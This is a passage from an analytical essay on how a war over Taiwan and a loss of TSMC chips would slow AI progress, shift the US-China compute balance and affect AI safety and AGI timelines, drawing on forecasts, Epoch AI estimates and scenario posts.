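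Under Dean's assumptions about chip speed and efficiency, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do 10^26 operations in about a month. Dean projected that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. A chip cutoff would therefore leave enough compute for training runs many times larger than 10^26 operations.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took Kaplan's figures as bad news for any plan to slow AI by controlling compute, and the same reasoning suggests that a war over Taiwan would slow AI less than most people assume. A commenter noted that the statement covers "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest could have used more.

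But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because AI companies use a great deal of compute on things other than the final training run. Dean expected the leading company to devote 35% of its compute to research experiments by 2027. Researchers need those experiments to find the better algorithms.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that can give a rough estimate of the slowdown. It treats software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45, where labor can come from people or AI systems. In the 90% case above, the world has half the expected compute after a year. If research compute falls short by the same proportion and labor doesn't change, software progress is about 27% slower than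 it would have been. After two years, it is about 44% slower, even with the remaining output doubling.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI caused about 80% of the past year's speedup in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that this share drops below half after accounting for growth in research compute. If so, new chips have contributed more to algorithmic progress than METR's estimate implies, and losing them would slow it more. Neither estimate is very secure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

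Some algorithmic improvements also work well only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and much larger ones 4 times as efficient. Researchers whose training runs had stopped growing would gain less from such methods. Davidson concludes that this effect is probably only a minor obstacle to AI systems rapidly improving AI software without more chips. A chip cutoff would matter least if an intelligence explosion of this kind had already begun.

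Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms normally bring two-thirds of AI progress and more compute brings the rest. In the 90% case, compute would contribute almost nothing at first, and algorithmic progress would slow by about a quarter. AI would then advance at a little more than half its usual pace for the first two years.

### A scenario in which the chips run out

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* is a story that responds to *AI 2027* and keeps most of its technical assumptions. In the story, a trade war and a depression have already cut the US off from most Taiwanese chips when China invades in late 2026. TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory. The US and China both rush to build the world's largest foundry, but this will take more than four years. Until then, compute has "a hard upper limit". By the end of 2027, AI progress has slowed to a crawl and a new AI winter is on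 the way.

The story can be a little misleading as an example of a chip shortage preventing AGI. Most people in it believe that AGI arrived in late 2026, although the systems can work for only about a day before they go wrong. Superhuman AI does not arrive, and the shortage is only one of the causes. The American president also limits how many chips the leading company may use for itself, and thousands of copies of the best Chinese model think too much alike to replace thousands of researchers.

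One reader objected that the story stops too soon, since it rules out superhuman AI in 2027 but leaves 2028 and 2029 open. The story's own numbers strengthen the objection. Its Chinese researchers believe they can still make AI about 100 times more efficient, while four years of normal compute growth, at 2.25-fold a year, would increase compute only about 26-fold. Even a tenfold efficiency gain, which is half of the possible improvement on a logarithmic scale, would make up for nearly three years of lost compute growth. The story avoids this by having the efficiency gains level off in 2027, which might happen, but the loss of TSMC doesn't explain it.

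### How much later would AGI arrive?

No forecaster seems to have published AGI dates conditional on a war over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* asks for such forecasts and cites only discussions more than two years old. The closest estimate is from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who give a 75% chance that a severe war would push AGI past 2042. That is of little use when many forecasters expect AGI much sooner.

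The illustration above allows a very rough estimate of the delay. At a little more than half the usual pace, a milestone 18 months away would take between two and a half and three years. If 90% of new chips disappeared in January 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from mid-2028 to about the second half of 2029. This estimate assumes that AI companies could keep their researchers and electricity, and it leaves out other effects of a war, such as cyberattacks on their data centers or a collapse in investment. If the cutoff came in early 2028 instead, the milestone would probably slip by only a few months, because most of the chips needed to reach it would already be installed.

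## Who would gain in the US-China race, and would AI become safer?

If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, the US would lose many more than China would, because it buys many more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) concludes that an invasion could turn the West's advantage in AI chips into a decisive Chinese one. It points out that China spends as much on its own chip industry each year as the CHIPS Act, the main American subsidy program for fabs, provides in total. But the US could lose more chips than China and still have more compute, since it starts with much more.

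### Who would have more compute after a cutoff?

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that its best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, estimates that Huawei's output will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million.

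If a cutoff stopped 90% of Nvidia's production, the remaining 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year would still be more than twice what Huawei makes. Nvidia would have to lose about 96% of its production for Huawei to match it. Losses could be that large at first, because so little advanced packaging takes place outside Taiwan.

Huawei would also have trouble keeping up its output, because it has relied on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's newer chips depend much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but China makes little of the fast memory they need. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

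China also rents a lot of compute from foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that these services give it the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei's output for the year. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that in a war the US would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The US could presumably cut off much of the rented compute too.

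Installed compute favors the US even more. Dean projected 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026. If American companies held 70% of them and China held 10%, as in *AI 2027*, the US would have 28 million and China 4 million. Even if the US then added no chips, and China added Huawei's output, which doubled every year, China would not catch up until late 2030.

The best argument that China would gain is that its fabs would probably keep running. According to the LessWrong post, stopping them would be hard without bombing, which the US might not risk in a war that wasn't mainly about AI. Over several years, the balance would depend on which country expanded chip production faster.

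### Was Aschenbrenner right that 7-nanometer chips are enough?

Aschenbrenner was nearly right about the cost of Chinese chips. Assuming Huawei's newest chip is priced at $20,000, Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's disadvantage in performance per dollar at about 3.4 times, slightly more than his estimate of two to three. But he left open how many chips China could make, and so far it has made too few. The main obstacle is memory, which Situational Awareness mentions only in footnotes.

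Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate that it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That makes it one of the largest AI data centers in China, but gives it only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of their range, 141,000, would be about 12%. They estimate that most of Horinger's chips are 910Cs, so the site may depend on processors from Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

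*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US. That advantage would matter less after a cutoff, because both countries would then be short of chips rather than electricity.

China trails America by much less in models than in compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead in models at three to six months, and both he and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, think it could grow to nine months. Parekh attributes the small gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies acted against all three. A war would probably restrict them further, although China could still try to steal models.

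China's best chance of gaining from a crisis is probably a settlement that loosens export controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, buying three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the purchase would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output. China could get these chips without running a captured fab. Benard and Feith argue in The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) that Washington should not treat Taiwan as one more issue to negotiate with Beijing.

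### Does a longer lead make AI safer?

Situational Awareness argues that the size of the American lead matters for safety as well as military power. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period to be the intelligence explosion, when AI could go from roughly human-level to vastly smarter within months. The leading country might need to pause for six months partway through, or move a large share of its compute to alignment research. A two-year lead would leave time for this, but he thinks that with a two-month lead the US would almost certainly race ahead for fear of China.

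He doesn't expect a treaty to solve the problem, because each country would be tempted to cheat with a secret crash program if a few months' lead could be decisive. He would wait until the US was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs in return for safety rules.

By this standard the American lead is already too short. A six-month pause would use up all of a three-to-six-month lead and two-thirds of a nine-month one. A chip shortage might lengthen the lead in calendar time. If both countries progressed at half speed, China would need a year to cover what now takes it six months. But the US would gain that extra time only if China slowed down as much as the US did.

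Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would allow the US to build a commanding lead. They expect countries to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope it will deter both sides from racing. The loss of Taiwan would make such sabotage more damaging, since nobody could quickly replace the chips in a wrecked data center. That might strengthen deterrence, but it would also make a first strike more tempting.

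### Could losing Taiwan leave the two countries level?

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a LessWrong post by Krym, tries to calculate how an invasion would change the US lead over China. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Krym uses two fictional companies from *AI 2027*, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In May 2025, OpenBrain has about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's grows fivefold, so without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031.

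In the calculation, China invades Taiwan in either March or November 2026, and OpenBrain then receives new chips 18 times more slowly. To compensate, the US government gives OpenBrain other American companies' compute, which multiplies its total compute by 2.5. DeepCent gets a similar boost when China merges its AI projects in May 2026. In January 2027, DeepCent steals OpenBrain's best model, bringing its accumulated progress level with OpenBrain's.

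The result depends on how strongly compute affects AI progress. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, OpenBrain keeps an eight-month lead after a November invasion or a three-month lead after a March one. If progress is proportional to compute, as it might be once AI systems do the research, DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain after 41 months if the invasion is in November and after 37 if it is in March. Krym concludes that an invasion would put the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* at risk, because OpenBrain could no longer pause to fix its AI without letting DeepCent overtake it.

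Krym dates parity to December 2028, though 41 months after May 2025 is October 2028. He thinks parity would then come too late to affect the outcome, but warns that it would come sooner if the US failed to merge its companies or had economic trouble.

A more serious problem is that Krym says an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips but cuts only the American supply. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year, so it would overtake OpenBrain's about 13 months after a November 2026 invasion, at roughly 11.5 million H100-equivalents by Dean's conversion. DeepCent would have to add more than nine million H100-equivalents in those 13 months, over ten times what Huawei makes in a year. If the invasion cut both companies' new supply 18-fold, OpenBrain would still have about 3.5 times as much compute as DeepCent in October 2028.

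This calculation also depends heavily on the theft. A stolen model could erase the American lead without any invasion. But the US would then need its advantage in compute to pull ahead again, and a chip shortage would slow it down. Parity is therefore possible, but it would require both effective Chinese espionage and the loss of Taiwan.

### Would the delay be good for safety?

The main potential benefit is extra time. If a war delayed the automation of AI research by a year, researchers would have longer to work on alignment and governments longer to write rules. Much of the alignment work could continue on existing models.

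But alignment research needs compute too, and it might not get much in a shortage. Better algorithms could also accumulate while chips were scarce and then cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the supply recovered, leaving people less time to react.

A war would also change who controlled AI and what they wanted from it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* warns that if leaders began to take AGI seriously during a war, the likely results would include secret state projects, assassinations, and attacks on fabs and data centers. There would be little room for safety research and even less for coordination between countries. The post acknowledges that sabotage could delay AGI significantly. Attacks on power grids and the collapse of US-China trade could delay it further, but none of this would make either government more careful.

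The US and China have some cooperation on AI that they could lose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, the two governments agreed in May 2026 that AI safety measures are important and planned their first official dialogue on AI for that September.

### McGuire's estimate of the risk

McGuire and Ottinger try to quantify the harm from lost cooperation between the US and China. They start with the chance that AI or a pandemic will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, then estimate how much of that risk depends on the two countries working together.

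| Input | Value | Percentage points left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI or biological catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 10 | Average of published forecasts |
| Share of the risk that people could prevent | 40% | 4 | Guess |
| Share of that which requires international coordination | 75% | 3 | Guess |
| Share of that which depends on US-China cooperation | 65% | 1.95 | Guess |
| Share of that cooperation lost after an invasion | 33% | 0.64 | Guess |

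An invasion would therefore add about 0.6 percentage points to the risk. McGuire and Ottinger introduce the last four inputs with "let's make up some numbers", so the result illustrates the argument more than it measures the risk. The first input is also uncertain. It combines a 7% risk from AI with a 3% risk from biology, and the 7% is the average of 12% from experts and 2% from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. For AI alone, the same calculation gives about 0.8 points with the experts' figure and 0.1 with the superforecasters'.

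The estimate also excludes any benefit from delay. If the extra time cut the 7% risk from AI by a tenth, that 0.7-point reduction would cancel out the harm. On the other hand, McGuire and Ottinger leave out the direct effects of a war, such as a rush to build AI weapons.

Their headline figure, a 1.5-point increase in all catastrophic risks, also adds two numbers that aren't comparable. The 0.9 points from nuclear war are already multiplied by a 37% chance of invasion, but the 0.6 points from lost cooperation on AI and biology are not. On their inputs, an invasion would bring a 2.5% chance of nuclear war and a total increase of about 3.1 points. Before anyone knows whether an invasion will happen, the total is about 1.2 points. In both cases the nuclear risk is much larger than the risk from lost cooperation, and it would probably outweigh the benefit of a year's delay.

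### What strategists propose

Hendrycks and colleagues want Western governments to subsidize advanced fabs at home. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, which built plants to enrich uranium as well as a laboratory to design the bomb. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the US, and the latest $100 billion is for packaging as well as fabs, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). But according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, these plants probably won't make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because of shortages of labor and water.

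American fabs could also leave Taiwan less safe. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says that Taiwan's unmatched chip industry gives the US a strong interest in protecting the island. That interest might weaken if the US could make its own chips. China would then have less to gain from cutting off the supply, but it might expect less US resistance. This is a reason to combine domestic production with a defense policy that doesn't depend on chips, not a reason to stay dependent on Taiwan's.

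McGuire and Ottinger would put more effort into deterring an invasion. They suggest that Taiwan buy cheap but lethal weapons, such as sea mines and small drones, and show that its reserves would fight. They would combine this with credible promises from Taiwan and the US that the island won't formally declare independence. Fan reports that David Feith has also warned against spending too little on this kind of defense.

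Kavanagh (2026) objects that if the US spent more on defense, China could do the same, and the resulting arms race might make war more likely and more damaging. The objection applies less to mines and drones in Taiwan, which are cheap and of little use for attacking China. However, they are better suited to stopping a landing than to breaking a blockade, and a blockade would be enough to cut off the chips.

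The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends using American dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability to both Americans and Beijing. Its own evidence suggests that Beijing will be hard to persuade. China wants Taiwan regardless of any economic benefit, and its regulators are considering a proposal to stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made at TSMC and other foreign fabs. If they adopt it, China will have even less to lose from a cutoff.

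The business case may work better in Washington, but in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) fears that TSMC's American investments will give the US such a large economic interest in Taiwan that it gets drawn into a war with a nuclear power. The opposite worry is that American fabs will make Washington care less about Taiwan. Both could be right at different times, since the Arizona fabs still need Taiwan's help but may need less of it later.

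Goldstein argues that protecting TSMC's fabs in Taiwan can't justify American military intervention. In any event, the chips are a weak reason to intervene and a much better reason to prevent a war, because a war would probably wreck the fabs or stop their exports even if the US won.
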